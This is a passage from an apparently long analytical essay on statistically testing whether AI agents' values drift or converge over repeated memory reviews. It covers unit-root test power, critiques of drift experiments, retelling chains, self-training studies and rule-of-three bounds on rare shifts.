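A test's power is the chance that it detects convergence when convergence exists. The table gives the power of the Dickey-Fuller test for chains of 100 values, based on Gonzalo and Lee's 10,000 simulated series for each case. All the series started at the attractor and contained no measurement noise.

| True λ | Half-life | Attractor known | Attractor estimated | Attractor and a steady trend estimated |
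|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 steps | 78% | 31% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 steps | 34% | 12% | 8% |

Since the test also rejects 5% of true random walks, a power of 8% or 12% is little better than chance. The middle column applies to most drift experiments, because nobody knows in advance where an agent's values would settle. The last column applies if the experimenter also allows for a slow, steady trend, and earlier arguments about self-modifying agents give her reason to. In that case, with a chain of 100 retellings, twice the usual length, and an attractor strong enough to halve any deviation in seven steps, the test would detect the attractor less than one time in five.

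Gonzalo and Lee defended the test by showing that telling λ = 1 from λ = 0.9 is about as hard as telling λ = 0.5 from λ = 0.4, which an ordinary test managed in 26% of series. The comparison is fair to the test but does not help much with drift, because confusing 1 with 0.9 changes the predicted spread after 10,000 steps more than fortyfold, while confusing 0.5 with 0.4 has almost no effect on where an agent is predicted to be.

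Measuring more often during a short experiment often adds less power than running the experiment for longer. If an agent's memory is reviewed nightly for fifty nights, scoring its values four times a day gives 200 scores instead of fifty, but the record still covers the same fifty days. Perron and Shiller (1984), in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, held the span of a record fixed and varied the number of observations within it. Over a wide range of cases, power depended more on the span than on the number of observations. For a runs test, which is based on streaks of movement in one direction, power fell rapidly when there were too many observations.

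Boswijk and Klaassen (2004) explain in *Why Frequency Matters for Unit Root Testing* that detecting a pull towards an average requires a record in which the process has returned to the average several times. Measuring more often does not add returns. In their example, a process loses 20% of its deviation each year and an economist has 25 annual observations. The test's power depends approximately on n(1 − λ), where n is the number of observations and 1 − λ is the share of the deviation lost between them, so here the product is 25 × 0.2 = 5. With 100 quarterly observations from the same 25 years, the product is still 5, because the process loses only about 5% of its deviation each quarter. A century of annual data also has 100 observations, but the product is 20, so the power is much higher.

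The same product can be used to estimate how long a drift experiment must be. At λ = 0.9 and 100 steps, or about fifteen half-lives, the product is 10, and the test detected convergence in 31% of cases. A chain with λ = 0.99 needs about 1,000 steps to reach 10. At fifty steps its product is 0.5, far below anything in the table, and the test would detect convergence hardly more often than its 5% false alarm rate.

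Frequent measurement can still help. *Test Consistency with Varying Sampling Frequency* (1991) confirmed that span matters more than frequency for testing a random walk, but found that closely spaced observations help in testing whether successive values are related. They can also help when most changes are small and a few are very large. Boswijk and Klaassen simulated eight years of such data, once as 2,000 daily values and once as 100 monthly ones. The standard test gained almost nothing from the daily values, but a test that accounted for the uneven sizes of the changes did about as well with eight years of daily data as with twelve years of monthly data.

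Agents may well produce changes of this kind, since most memory writes are routine and a few alter the self-description. But the gain in that simulation was a factor of 1.5, while a year of memory writes is 190 times as long as a fifty-step chain. The test also requires a good model of how the sizes of the changes vary, which is hard to get from fifty steps. And if one of the large changes is a permanent shift, a standard test can mistake the chain for a random walk even if it is stable before and after the shift.

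### A contest in classifying random motion

Physicists face the same problem when they track a molecule in a cell to learn what kind of random motion it follows. *Objective comparison of methods to decode anomalous diffusion* (Muñoz-Gil, Volpe and colleagues, 2021) describes the Anomalous Diffusion (AnDi) challenge, an open competition in which teams applied their own methods to the same simulated tracks.

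One task was to estimate an exponent α that describes how fast the motion spreads. The average squared distance from the start grows as the number of steps to the power α. A random walk has α = 1, and a process that has stopped spreading has α = 0. Thirteen teams took part. The best methods used machine learning, and their average error fell quickly towards about 0.1 as the tracks grew longer.

For the example at the start, a chain with λ = 0.99 that begins at its attractor, the variance formula gives a local exponent of about 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.58 at 50 steps, compared with 1 for a random walk. The difference at 10 steps is about as large as the best methods' error on much longer tracks. A method that accurate could detect the difference at 50 steps, but only if its error on 50 noisy points were close to its error on long tracks.

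In another task, fourteen teams had to identify which of five kinds of random motion had produced a track. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues scored them with the F1 measure, which is 1 for perfect classification and would be about 0.2 for guessing among five equally common kinds. The best teams scored between 0.6 and 0.8 even on very short and noisy tracks, which is more encouraging than the power figures for the Dickey-Fuller test. However, the teams knew the five candidates and could train on unlimited simulated examples of each, and nobody has such a list for the memory of an AI agent. Saturating convergence was also not among the five, so the scores are a guide to how accuracy depends on track length and noise, but are little help in judging how well a random walk can be told from convergence.

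All methods did worst when α was close to 1, where the five kinds of motion become nearly identical to an ordinary random walk. The traditional method fits a curve to the squared distances. As expected from the regression example, errors in locating the particle made this method systematically underestimate α, so motion appeared more confined than it was. The best machine-learning methods largely avoided this bias.

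The organisers also supplied real tracks, including some of telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, in the nuclei of mammalian cells. Earlier work had found an exponent of about 0.5 at short and intermediate times, consistent with partial confinement, and close to 1 at long times, as in an ordinary random walk. The contest's leading methods did not detect this change and assigned each track something like an average, typically between 0.61 and 0.75. A short record of an agent could mislead in the same way if the measured values hovered around one level for a few dozen steps while that level itself drifted.

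### Eight turns in *Drift No More?*

The best-known argument that drift in language models levels off comes from Dongre and colleagues. They asked models to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, they gave increasingly strong instructions that conflicted with these rules, first asking for a slightly more conversational style, then for a personal anecdote. They measured the models' divergence from GPT-4.1, both in this task and in longer simulated conversations with airline and retail service agents.

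Divergence fluctuated around a different level for each model, rather than rising from turn to turn as it should have if it built up without limit. Dongre and colleagues regressed the change in divergence on its current level. Without reminders of the original rules, the slopes were −0.957 for GPT-4.1, −1.049 for Llama-3.1-70B and −1.432 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers interpreted the negative slopes as a pull towards a stable equilibrium.

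A slope near −1 has a simpler explanation, however. Suppose the divergence at each turn is a fixed mean plus fresh noise, D(t) = m + u(t), and no turn has any influence on the next. The change between turns is then u(t+1) − u(t). The next turn's noise is unrelated to the present level, while the present turn's noise appears in the level with a plus sign and in the change with a minus sign. So

slope = −Var(u) / Var(u) = −1

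The value after a high one tends to be lower simply because most values are lower than a high value, not because any force pulls it down. This is the case λ = 0 in the convergence formula, where none of a deviation carries over to the next step.

The other reported figures fit this explanation closely. Independent noise would give an R² of 0.5, and the baseline fits for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B both have an R² of 0.494. In a record this short, the slopes would average about −1.14 and typically vary by about 0.4 from one record to the next. All three baseline slopes are well within that range.

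Dongre and colleagues also cite strong rank correlations between level and change, below −0.7, as a sign of the restoring force. Independent, normally distributed noise gives about −0.69 on average. Two of the six correlations they report, −0.321 and −0.536, are weaker than −0.7. Each fit also appears to use a single eight-turn series, either from one conversation or from an average of several. Eight turns contain seven changes, and with seven pairs and no ties, a rank correlation can only be a multiple of 1/28. All six reported values are multiples of 1/28 (−0.321 is −9/28, −0.750 is −21/28, and −0.893 is −25/28, for example), and six or eight pairs could not have produced them.

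On seven pairs, the reported fits correspond to Dickey-Fuller ratios of about −2.2 for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B and −3.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The threshold is −2.89 for 100 observations and more negative for shorter records, so the GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B baseline series are compatible with a random walk. The Llama-3.1-8B series may meet the threshold, but its slope implies λ = −0.43. At that value the deviation changes sign at every turn, whereas the theory describes a gradual return.

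The paper's theory requires λ to lie between 0 and 1, and therefore a slope between −1 and 0. Only one of the six slopes, the GPT-4.1 baseline, meets this condition. The slope for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders was −2.444. Taken literally, this means each deviation switches to the other side of the equilibrium and grows by 44% per turn, so the equilibrium would be unstable. More plausibly, two reminders and a lot of noise in seven pairs produced an odd slope.

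GPT-4.1 is close to a control because it was both a tested model and the reference. Its divergence from itself should be nearly zero, and most of what remains should be measurement noise. Yet the regression gives it a slope of almost −1 and an equilibrium at 1.8, as if it too had a restoring force.

None of this shows that the models were drifting. A fixed mean with independent noise is stable, and it may be the right description of these conversations, in which the original rules stayed in the prompt throughout. But slow drift would look the same in a chain this short. If the true divergence followed a random walk and the noise were three times as large as the walk's steps, the expected slope over seven pairs would be around −0.9 before any small-sample bias. After 10,000 steps, the walk's spread would be about 33 times the size of the noise.

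Some of the evidence compares averages instead of relying on the regression, so neither the bias nor the false pull affects it. In the service conversations, reminding the models of the user's goal lowered their average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the scores that another model gave them for staying on task by 16% to 27%. The fitted equilibria are less consistent. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the equilibrium for two models but raised it for Llama-3.1-70B, from 14.8 to 15.7.

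Dongre and colleagues also checked their slopes by bootstrapping: they repeatedly drew conversations at random from their data, refitted the line and measured how much the slope varied. The 95% confidence intervals contained only negative slopes, so one unusual conversation probably did not produce the result. But bootstrapping cannot remove a bias that every short conversation shares, and independent noise, a noisy random walk and real convergence would all be expected to produce a negative slope. They present their equation as a way to interpret the observations and explicitly do not claim a universal proof.

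The flat records are also evidence against fast growth. For Llama-3.1-70B, the divergence stayed around 15, with noise of about 4.3 per turn. The slope of a straight line fitted to eight such values has a standard error of about 0.66 per turn, so a flat record rules out steady growth of more than about 1.6 per turn. That is enough to reject the common fear that models deteriorate badly within a few turns of conflicting instructions. Growth of 0.1 per turn would add less than one unit by the eighth turn, well below the noise, but 100 units over a thousand turns.

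## Evidence that chains converge within fifty steps

Many chains started from very different states can give better evidence of convergence than a single short record, because the experimenter can check whether the chains end up alike. Suppose an insulting online comment and a dry scientific abstract are equally polite after fifty retellings. A random walk would have kept the average difference between such texts and added noise, so something in the process must have pulled them together. Several experiments have found such convergence within fifty steps, and a theory of learning explains why it should happen.

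### Where retold texts end up

Perez and colleagues chose their 20 starting texts to cover a wide range of toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Five were scientific abstracts, ten were news articles and five were comments from social media. Each combination of model and instruction produced 100 chains, and for each property the researchers fitted a straight line to the 100 pairs of first and last values:

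x(50) = a + b·x(0)

The slope b is the share of the initial differences that survives the whole chain. If another fifty retellings had the same effect, one could put x(50) back into the formula to predict x(100), and so on. The predictions stop changing at the value m that satisfies m = a + b·m, which gives

m = a / (1 − b)

After k rounds of fifty retellings, the remaining distance from m is b^k times the original distance. Perez and colleagues call m the position of the attractor and 1 − b its strength. For example, if a = 0.3 and b = 0.4 on the positivity scale, which runs from −1 to 1, the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at −0.5 should reach 0.1 after fifty steps and 0.34 after a hundred.

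The slope was between −1 and 1 for every combination of model, instruction and property, so by this definition every combination had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, exceeding those for length by 0.24 to 0.47 (95% credible interval), and its scores quickly gathered in a narrow peak near zero. Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than strict ones. One example with GPT-3.5 started from an angry message to a former friend who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. Fifty continuations turned it into a eulogy for a dear friend, while fifty rephrasings removed the insults but still ended the friendship over the same remarks.

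The researchers repeated the experiment on one model with 100 starting texts instead of 20. In 23 of 24 cases, the new estimates matched the old ones or came very close.

The slope b covers all fifty steps, so an attractor with a strength of 0.5 is much weaker at each single step. If every step works the same way, b equals λ^50, where λ is the slope for one step. The table uses this formula to convert strengths into half-lives.

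| Strength over 50 steps | λ per step | Half-life | Starting gap left after 365 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.955 | 15 steps | almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.986 | 50 steps | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.996 | 155 steps | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 329 steps | 46% |

An attractor that looks weak in a fifty-step experiment could thus have a large effect over a year of nightly memory reviews.

The conversion fails if most of the change happens in the first retelling. That step may well be unusual, because the first model in a chain receives human writing and all the later ones receive a model's writing. If the first step halved every difference and the other 49 changed nothing, b would be 0.5, the same as with a steady half-life of 50 steps. But the differences would stay the same size however long the chain ran. In most conditions, the scores continued to move away from their first-step values, though less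 often when the instruction was to rephrase.

Perez and colleagues also tested whether the first ten steps could predict the outcome. They refitted their lines to those steps alone and compared the predicted attractors with the texts at step fifty. The scores had moved towards the predicted positions and bunched together more where the predicted attractor was stronger. The researchers judged this by eye and gave no figure for the prediction error. The same data would allow a stricter test. If λ is constant, the slope over fifty steps should be the fifth power of the slope over ten, so a ten-step slope of 0.8 should fall to 0.33. If the slope were still 0.8 at step fifty, the pull would have stopped early.

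Even so, this is direct evidence that a ten-step chain can predict something about a fifty-step one, which a single response often cannot. For example, with one starting text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic by the ninth.

### Repeated sentences, pictures and programs

Exact repetition can be even better evidence of convergence. Geng and colleagues had four models repeatedly rephrase 450 sentences from books, film scripts and BBC news. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, most chains soon settled on one sentence or began to alternate between a few versions. As long as the model, prompt and hardware stay the same, greedy decoding gives the same output for the same input, so a chain that returns to an earlier sentence at step six will still be repeating the same cycle at step 10,000.

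Under sampling, the model picks each word partly at random, so a different sentence can follow when an earlier one recurs. GPT-4o-mini's chains produced an average of 24 to 31 distinct sentences in 50 steps, depending on the kind of text. When Geng and colleagues extended these chains to 500 steps, the averages rose to between 104 and 163. In the last 50 steps, 66% to 76% of the chains were still producing sentences they hadn't produced before.

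A settled chain can keep varying its sentences, just as a settled score keeps fluctuating around its attractor, so new wording does not prove that a chain is drifting. To check for drift, the researchers fitted a transition rule to the first 250 steps of each chain. They treated each sentence the chain had visited at least five times as a state, typically about ten in all, and grouped all the others into one additional state. They then calculated how much time the chain should spend on each sentence in the long run.

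For the second 250 steps, this prediction put 31% to 41% of the time in the wrong place. Assuming that the second half would look like the first was more accurate, with 25% to 33% in the wrong place. They concluded that the chains had not settled after 500 steps. But some mismatch would occur by chance even in a settled chain, because 250 sentences that each depend on the last contain much less information than 250 independent ones.

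Longer texts take longer to repeat exactly. Longer starting sentences usually led to a greater number of distinct versions. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase whole paragraphs, exact repeats were rare within fifty steps, although single sentences often recurred. An agent's memory file is usually much longer than a paragraph, so waiting for an exact repeat is unlikely to be a useful test of whether the agent has settled.

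Computer programs allow a cleaner comparison because their structure is easy to separate from their details. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran chains of 300 steps in which a model repeatedly altered a short program for steering an agent around a grid. They kept every valid change, good or bad, so that only the model's tendencies influenced where the chain went. They counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons, which preserve a program's control structure but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

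Of 150 chains with 50 differently worded instructions, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. From the same starting programs, conventional random mutation visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons, so the chains had not run out of possible programs. With most instructions, the chains stopped producing new programs within 50 to 100 steps.

With a few instructions, the chains never converged. When Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications", the model averaged 269 distinct programs in 300 steps, and the count was still rising almost linearly at the end. When they asked for "a small mutation", it averaged 52 programs and only 1.7 skeletons. Instructions with similar meanings could produce very different results, and so could different models. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited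 up to 301, a new one at every step. A developer who sees chains converge with one prompt and one model can't assume they will still converge if either changes.

Loops that alternate between pictures and text also converge. Gurkan and colleagues summarise a study by Hintze and co-workers in which one model described an image, another drew a new image from the description, and the cycle repeated. The 700 loops, run at seven temperature settings, ended up in twelve kinds of picture.

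### Traits passed from one model to the next

Of the self-training experiments, those by Roe and colleagues come closest to measuring values rather than sentences or pictures. They first trained a model to have a trait such as misanthropy, sycophancy or superstitious optimism. In each later cycle, they trained a fresh copy of the initial model on text from the previous cycle.

Traits usually stayed level or faded. With enough training examples, a mystical and effusive tone that the researchers call "bliss" stayed roughly level for 20 cycles. In the experiments that used documents instead of chat responses, only 12 of 270 trials met the researchers' 15-point criterion for amplification.

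Amplification in the chat experiments was also sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the first round used 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. The growth did not recur in any of ten repeats of the successful run with new random seeds. For sycophancy, it recurred in five of ten. When a trait did grow, the text usually became less coherent, and the most optimistic model ended up writing little but lucky emojis.

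These results are reassuring, but a trait can stay level without the chain converging. In a retelling chain with a strong attractor, later texts stop depending on the starting text. The "bliss" models still depended on their starting point after 20 cycles, as one would expect if λ were close to 1 and the steps were small. The 15-point criterion could also miss slow drift, since a steady drift of half a point per cycle adds up to only ten points in 20 cycles.

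Restarting from the initial model may itself limit how much traits grow, because each new model has to learn the trait again from the data. Roe and colleagues removed the restart in experiments with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. Each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights and treated the latest model's responses as the preferred ones. Traits grew over a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme level. The text stayed fairly coherent, although the sentences became very short. When the researchers went back to restarting from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared.

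*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* also restarts from the base model at each generation, and it directly tests whether the starting point matters. One set of chains began with natural text and another with artificial text whose grammar was perfectly regular. Both were scored on systematicity, which is high when sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Over ten generations, the score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in the first set and from 0.52 to 0.33 in the second. The gap between them shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, a half-life of about four generations.

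However, the chains were still changing after they had converged on each other. In the chains that began with natural text, systematicity rose to 0.47 at the third generation, then fell to 0.38 at the seventh and was still falling at the tenth. An experimenter who stopped at the third generation would have concluded that self-training makes language more systematic.

Some rapid convergence in self-training comes from the sampling software. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced one kind of collapse to the random numbers used in sampling. The program they used, vLLM, gives every candidate token a random draw and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to draw. If an experimenter sets a single seed for a batch, every request in the batch gets the same draws. A token with a very small draw at the tenth position will then win that position in many unrelated texts. The next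 model trains on these texts and learns to favour the token. If the seed stays the same, the token gets the same small draw again when that model generates text.

When every request in every generation used the same seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences in the output of StableLM-2-1.6B, a small model, fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When requests shared a seed that changed each generation, the share ended at 0.95, and when each request had its own seed, it stayed above 0.99. The first chain would have appeared to have a powerful attractor. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in the code of one published self-training study.

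With the repeated seed removed, five of the eight models drifted slowly. Over three generations, their perplexity rose by a third in the smallest case and about doubled in the largest. The other three models became incoherent. Neither result looks much like convergence, although three generations are too few to tell whether the slow drift would have levelled off.

### Convergence to the learner's bias

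Research on how people pass on language suggests why a chain's starting point might stop mattering. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed a chain of learners who reason by Bayes' rule and share the same prior, meaning the probabilities they give to the possible languages before hearing any speech. Each learner hears sentences from the previous one, updates these probabilities, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces sentences in it for the next learner. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* recounts their proof that the chain converges to the prior, whatever language the first learner spoke.

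The core of the proof is short. Suppose that one learner's language h follows the prior p(h). The sentences d that this learner produces then have the overall probability

p(d) = Σ p(d | h)·p(h), summed over all languages h

The next learner picks language h′ with probability

Σ p(h′ | d)·p(d), summed over all possible sentences d

and by Bayes' rule this sum is p(h′), the prior again. The prior therefore reproduces itself from one learner to the next. If the chain can get from every language to every other, no other distribution does so.

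For chains of language models, the model's built-in habits would serve as the prior. This is the best argument for short experiments, because a developer could learn where an agent will end up by studying the model instead of running the agent for a year. However, the theorem does not establish how long convergence takes, which depends on how faithfully the learners copy one another.

Suppose the prior gives language A 80% and language B 20%, and each learner hears a single word. If speakers use a word typical of their own language 90% of the time and a word typical of the other language the rest of the time, λ is 0.53 and the half-life is about one generation. If they use their own typical word 99.9% of the time, λ is 0.994 and the half-life is 111 generations. In the long run, both chains spend 80% of their generations in A. Anna Rafferty, Griffiths and Dan Klein later calculated that convergence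 takes on the order of n log n generations for a language with n yes-or-no features, so chains with more to pass on take longer.

The pull comes from what each learner adds to the data. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses generators that add nothing of their own. They write new text with the same word frequencies as the existing text, so they lose words only by chance, as in the simplest case that Shumailov and colleagues analysed.

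Let μ be the share of one group of words, so that μ(1 − μ) measures how mixed the text is. If each generation replaces all of the text with a sample of M words, the variance formula given by Riis implies that μ(1 − μ) is multiplied by 1 − 1/M per generation on average. Its half-life is about 0.69·M generations, which is 69 for a sample of 100 words and about 83,000 for a sample of 120,000. With an unlimited sample there is no random loss, and a continuous range of different texts can reproduce themselves exactly, so the system would look stable in a short experiment wherever it started.

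The retelling chains show that language models influence the result, but it also depends on which outputs the process keeps. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* includes a condition in which only the 70% of passages that scored best on comprehension tasks went into the next round of training. After ten generations, systematicity was 0.48, compared with 0.31 for the same base model without a filter. Discarding 30% of the passages at random made no significant difference.

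In a related result, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model scores its own answers and trains on the scores, the influence of the starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof assumes that, in every round, the model's most likely answer has at least a certain probability and leads the second most likely by a minimum margin. An experimenter can check this in the first few rounds but has to assume it for the later ones. The score is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, so the model is trained to agree with itself, and it could do so perfectly while holding a value that nobody wanted it to have.

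### One attractor or several

A straight-line fit from first to last values assumes a single attractor. In the retelling experiment, the positivity scores from Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B formed two separate peaks, so a straight line describes the process badly.

If every text with a negative starting score ended at −0.5, every text with a positive one ended at +0.5, and the starting scores were spread evenly from −1 to 1, the fitted line would have a slope of 0.75 and pass through zero. Under this method, that result would count as a weak attractor at 0. It would imply that texts move gradually towards neutrality over the next few hundred steps, when in fact none of them would move. If the chains went to the two peaks at random instead, the slope would be zero, which would count as an attractor of maximum strength at a score where no chain settles.

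The twelve kinds of picture in the image loops raise the same problem. An average over 700 loops is not much help to someone running a single agent, because that agent will be near one attractor at a time and may move to another.

Some retelling chains changed abruptly. When Mistral-7B had to continue a text about making xiangqi, or Chinese chess, accessible to people with disabilities, the text went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step. By step 45 it consisted of hashtags and brief descriptions. In this group of chains, text length rose abruptly, then fell just as abruptly to its earlier level. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before fitting their lines because a few enormous texts would have distorted the results. That was reasonable for estimating a typical attractor, but it also removed the kind of event that matters most to someone planning a long deployment.

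### Fast measures and slow ones

A chain can settle in one respect while it is still changing in another. In the program experiment, many chains settled early into one or two skeletons, while the details kept changing. The angry message about Vietnam lost its insults but kept its complaint through fifty rephrasings, so its tone changed much faster than its content.

The speeds can differ even within a single measure. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, models replaced irregular verb forms with regular ones. Rare forms such as "wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, while common forms such as "went" survived until the tenth. The overall share of regular forms rose from 0.62 at the start to 0.80 after seven generations and 0.87 after ten, so it was still rising when the experiment ended.

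A measure can also stay flat because it doesn't detect the change. One of the models that Liu and Han trained with separate seeds, Granite-3.3-2B, produced word salad in the second generation. In the third, 93% of its samples contained long runs of symbols. Its diversity score stayed near 1 throughout because the nonsense samples all differed from one another.

Some changes began only after a short experiment would have ended. One chain, which used a new shared seed for each generation, looked almost perfectly stable at the third generation. The phrase "British Army Chief General" first appeared in the fourth generation and had spread to 15% of samples by the eighth.

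Suppose toxicity has a persistence of 0.8 per step and one of the agent's values has a persistence of 0.999. After fifty steps, about 0.001% of the starting gap in toxicity remains, and 95% of the gap in the value remains. An experimenter would probably conclude that retelling controls toxicity but doesn't affect the value. After 10,000 steps, almost none of the gap in the value would remain either.

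The rise and fall of systematicity suggests that such slow changes can exist. In the convergence formula with one attractor and a constant λ between 0 and 1, the average gap can only shrink, so the average score cannot first rise and then fall below its starting level. Something else in the models must also have been changing. None of these experiments tracked a fast measure such as tone together with an agent's values over hundreds of steps, so they can't show how much more slowly the values change.

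### Judging convergence from inside a chain

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, they explore a complicated probability distribution by taking many random steps through it, and they have to decide when the chain of steps has run long enough. The statistician Charles Geyer calls it pseudo-convergence when a chain looks settled only because it has not yet left one region of its possible states.

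In the two-language example, if speakers use their own typical word 99.9% of the time, a chain that starts in B has a 78% chance of never leaving B in fifty generations. The record would then look stable, even though the chain will eventually spend most of its time in A.

Some experiments stop when the chain seems to have settled. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used loops of image generation and description to study how the apparent age and gender of the people in the images changed. Each loop ended when two consecutive outputs were similar enough, or after a set number of rounds. But two similar outputs show only that one step was small, and the chain could still drift any distance afterwards. A random walk with small steps would pass the similarity test almost immediately. The test would also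 fail a completely predictable chain that alternated forever between two very different outputs.

Fitting a transition rule does not solve the problem either. The rules Geng and colleagues fitted to their long chains imply half-lives of less than two steps, partly because of how they smoothed their counts. If those half-lives were accurate, the chains would have settled almost at once, yet most were still producing new sentences after 450 steps. The fitted rules mainly described movement among the sentences a chain had already visited often, and grouped all the others together.

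Better analysis cannot recover information that the record lacks. Suppose that under one rule the chain can never leave its present region, and under another it has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving at each step. If the chain stays in the region for all fifty recorded steps, that record is only 1.05 times as probable under the first rule as under the second. It therefore barely favours permanent stability over a process that would leave after 1,000 steps on average.

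Starting from many different states gives some protection, and this is the main strength of the retelling experiment. If some chains start in A and others in B and neither group moves, the difference between them is obvious. But the method can reveal only regions that at least one chain starts in or reaches. Perez and colleagues used ordinary human writing that varied widely in toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, so their chains may have missed attractors far from such texts. A company that tested a hundred copies of one agent, all with the same file of values, would have much less protection. The copies would stay similar until one of them left the region where they all began, and until then their similarity would look like convergence.

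## Rare abrupt shifts and the number of steps needed to see them

Whether an agent leaves the region where it started depends on the hazard, which is the chance of a shift in any one step. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000, a short chain will almost certainly contain no shift, but a deployment of 10,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one. The average wait for a shift is 10,000 steps, but some agents would shift two or three times in that period and others not at all, so the chance is below 100%.

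An experimenter doesn't know the hazard and has to infer it from the shifts she sees, which will often be none. Suppose she observes N steps without a shift. If the hazard were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^N. The highest hazard that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If no shift occurs in N steps, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the chance of a shift at each step. If the chance were higher, N steps would contain at least one shift more than 95% of the time.

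In the telephone-game experiment, each combination of model and instruction had 100 chains of 50 steps, for a total of 5,000 steps. If none of those steps had contained a shift, the hazard could still have been as high as 6 in 10,000 per step. At that hazard, the chance of at least one shift in 10,000 steps is 99.8%. If the hazard were 1 in 10,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no shifts in any of the 100 chains.

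To show that the chance of a shift over 10,000 steps is below 5%, the experimenter has to show that the hazard per step is below −ln(0.95)/10,000, or about 5 in a million. That takes roughly 585,000 steps without a shift, or 11,700 chains of fifty steps each. The test therefore needs about 58 times as many steps as the deployment. The table applies this ratio to the yearly counts worked out earlier for different kinds of step.

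| Step that could cause a shift | Steps in a year | Shift-free steps needed | Fifty-step chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly memory review | 365 | 21,000 | 430 |
| Reflection | up to 1,095 | 64,000 | 1,300 |
| Memory write | 9,500 | 556,000 | 11,100 |

If only nightly reviews can cause shifts, the test is smaller than the telephone-game experiment, which had 1,800 chains. But the numbers in the table hold only if the experimenter recognises every shift, and a toxicity score could easily miss a change in an agent's priorities. If her measure misses half the shifts, she needs twice as many steps. A single shift during the test also raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the test needs 925,000 steps instead of 585,000. The 5% chance is also per agent, so a company that runs 1,000 agents should still expect about 50 to shift.

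### Aircraft, cars and failure-free testing

Engineers faced this problem with software that controls aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for the chance that a program fails at least once in n inputs. They considered a requirement that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets it fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They concluded that testing cannot establish reliability this high.

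A 5% chance over 10,000 steps is a far easier target. Testing agents can also be faster because many of their steps are rare in use but quick to simulate. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input per day would need only 1.3 years of testing to show that it met the same aircraft standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. If an experimenter can simulate one night's memory review in a minute, 585,000 reviews take 406 days on one machine and about four days on a hundred. Checking the results takes additional time. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it, and checking an agent's values may require a long series of test dilemmas.

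*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, with miles in place of steps, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the time of the report. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the full distance.

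Estimating a failure rate takes even more data than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 failures, which in their case meant 8.8 billion miles of driving. For an agent with a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per step, observing 96 shifts would take nearly a million steps.

The rule of three guards against the worst plausible hazard. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, instead calculated the probability that a program will keep working, averaged over all the failure rates it might have. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate, the chance of getting through another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

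t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for 1,000 more. By the same formula, an agent whose test copies have made 5,000 steps without a shift has a one-in-three chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one. A 95% chance would require 190,000 test steps without a shift, about a third as many as under the rule of three.

Most developers have some opinion of a system's safety before they test it. A post on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock considered only a car's accident-free miles, when nobody would build one without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the evidence from testing any stronger. As the post also acknowledges, confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. In an example from Littlewood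 and Strigini, an engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

For an agent, such prior confidence might come from its design. If the software prevents the agent from editing its file of values, a developer has good reason to think that no shift will come from such edits. She can be less confident about shifts that start in the agent's ordinary notes.

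### Hazards that change with age

All these calculations treat 100 chains of 50 steps as equivalent to one chain of 5,000. They are equivalent only if the hazard is the same at step 10 as at step 9,000, and the same in every copy. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point that a prediction succeeds only if the observed failure process resembles the one being predicted.

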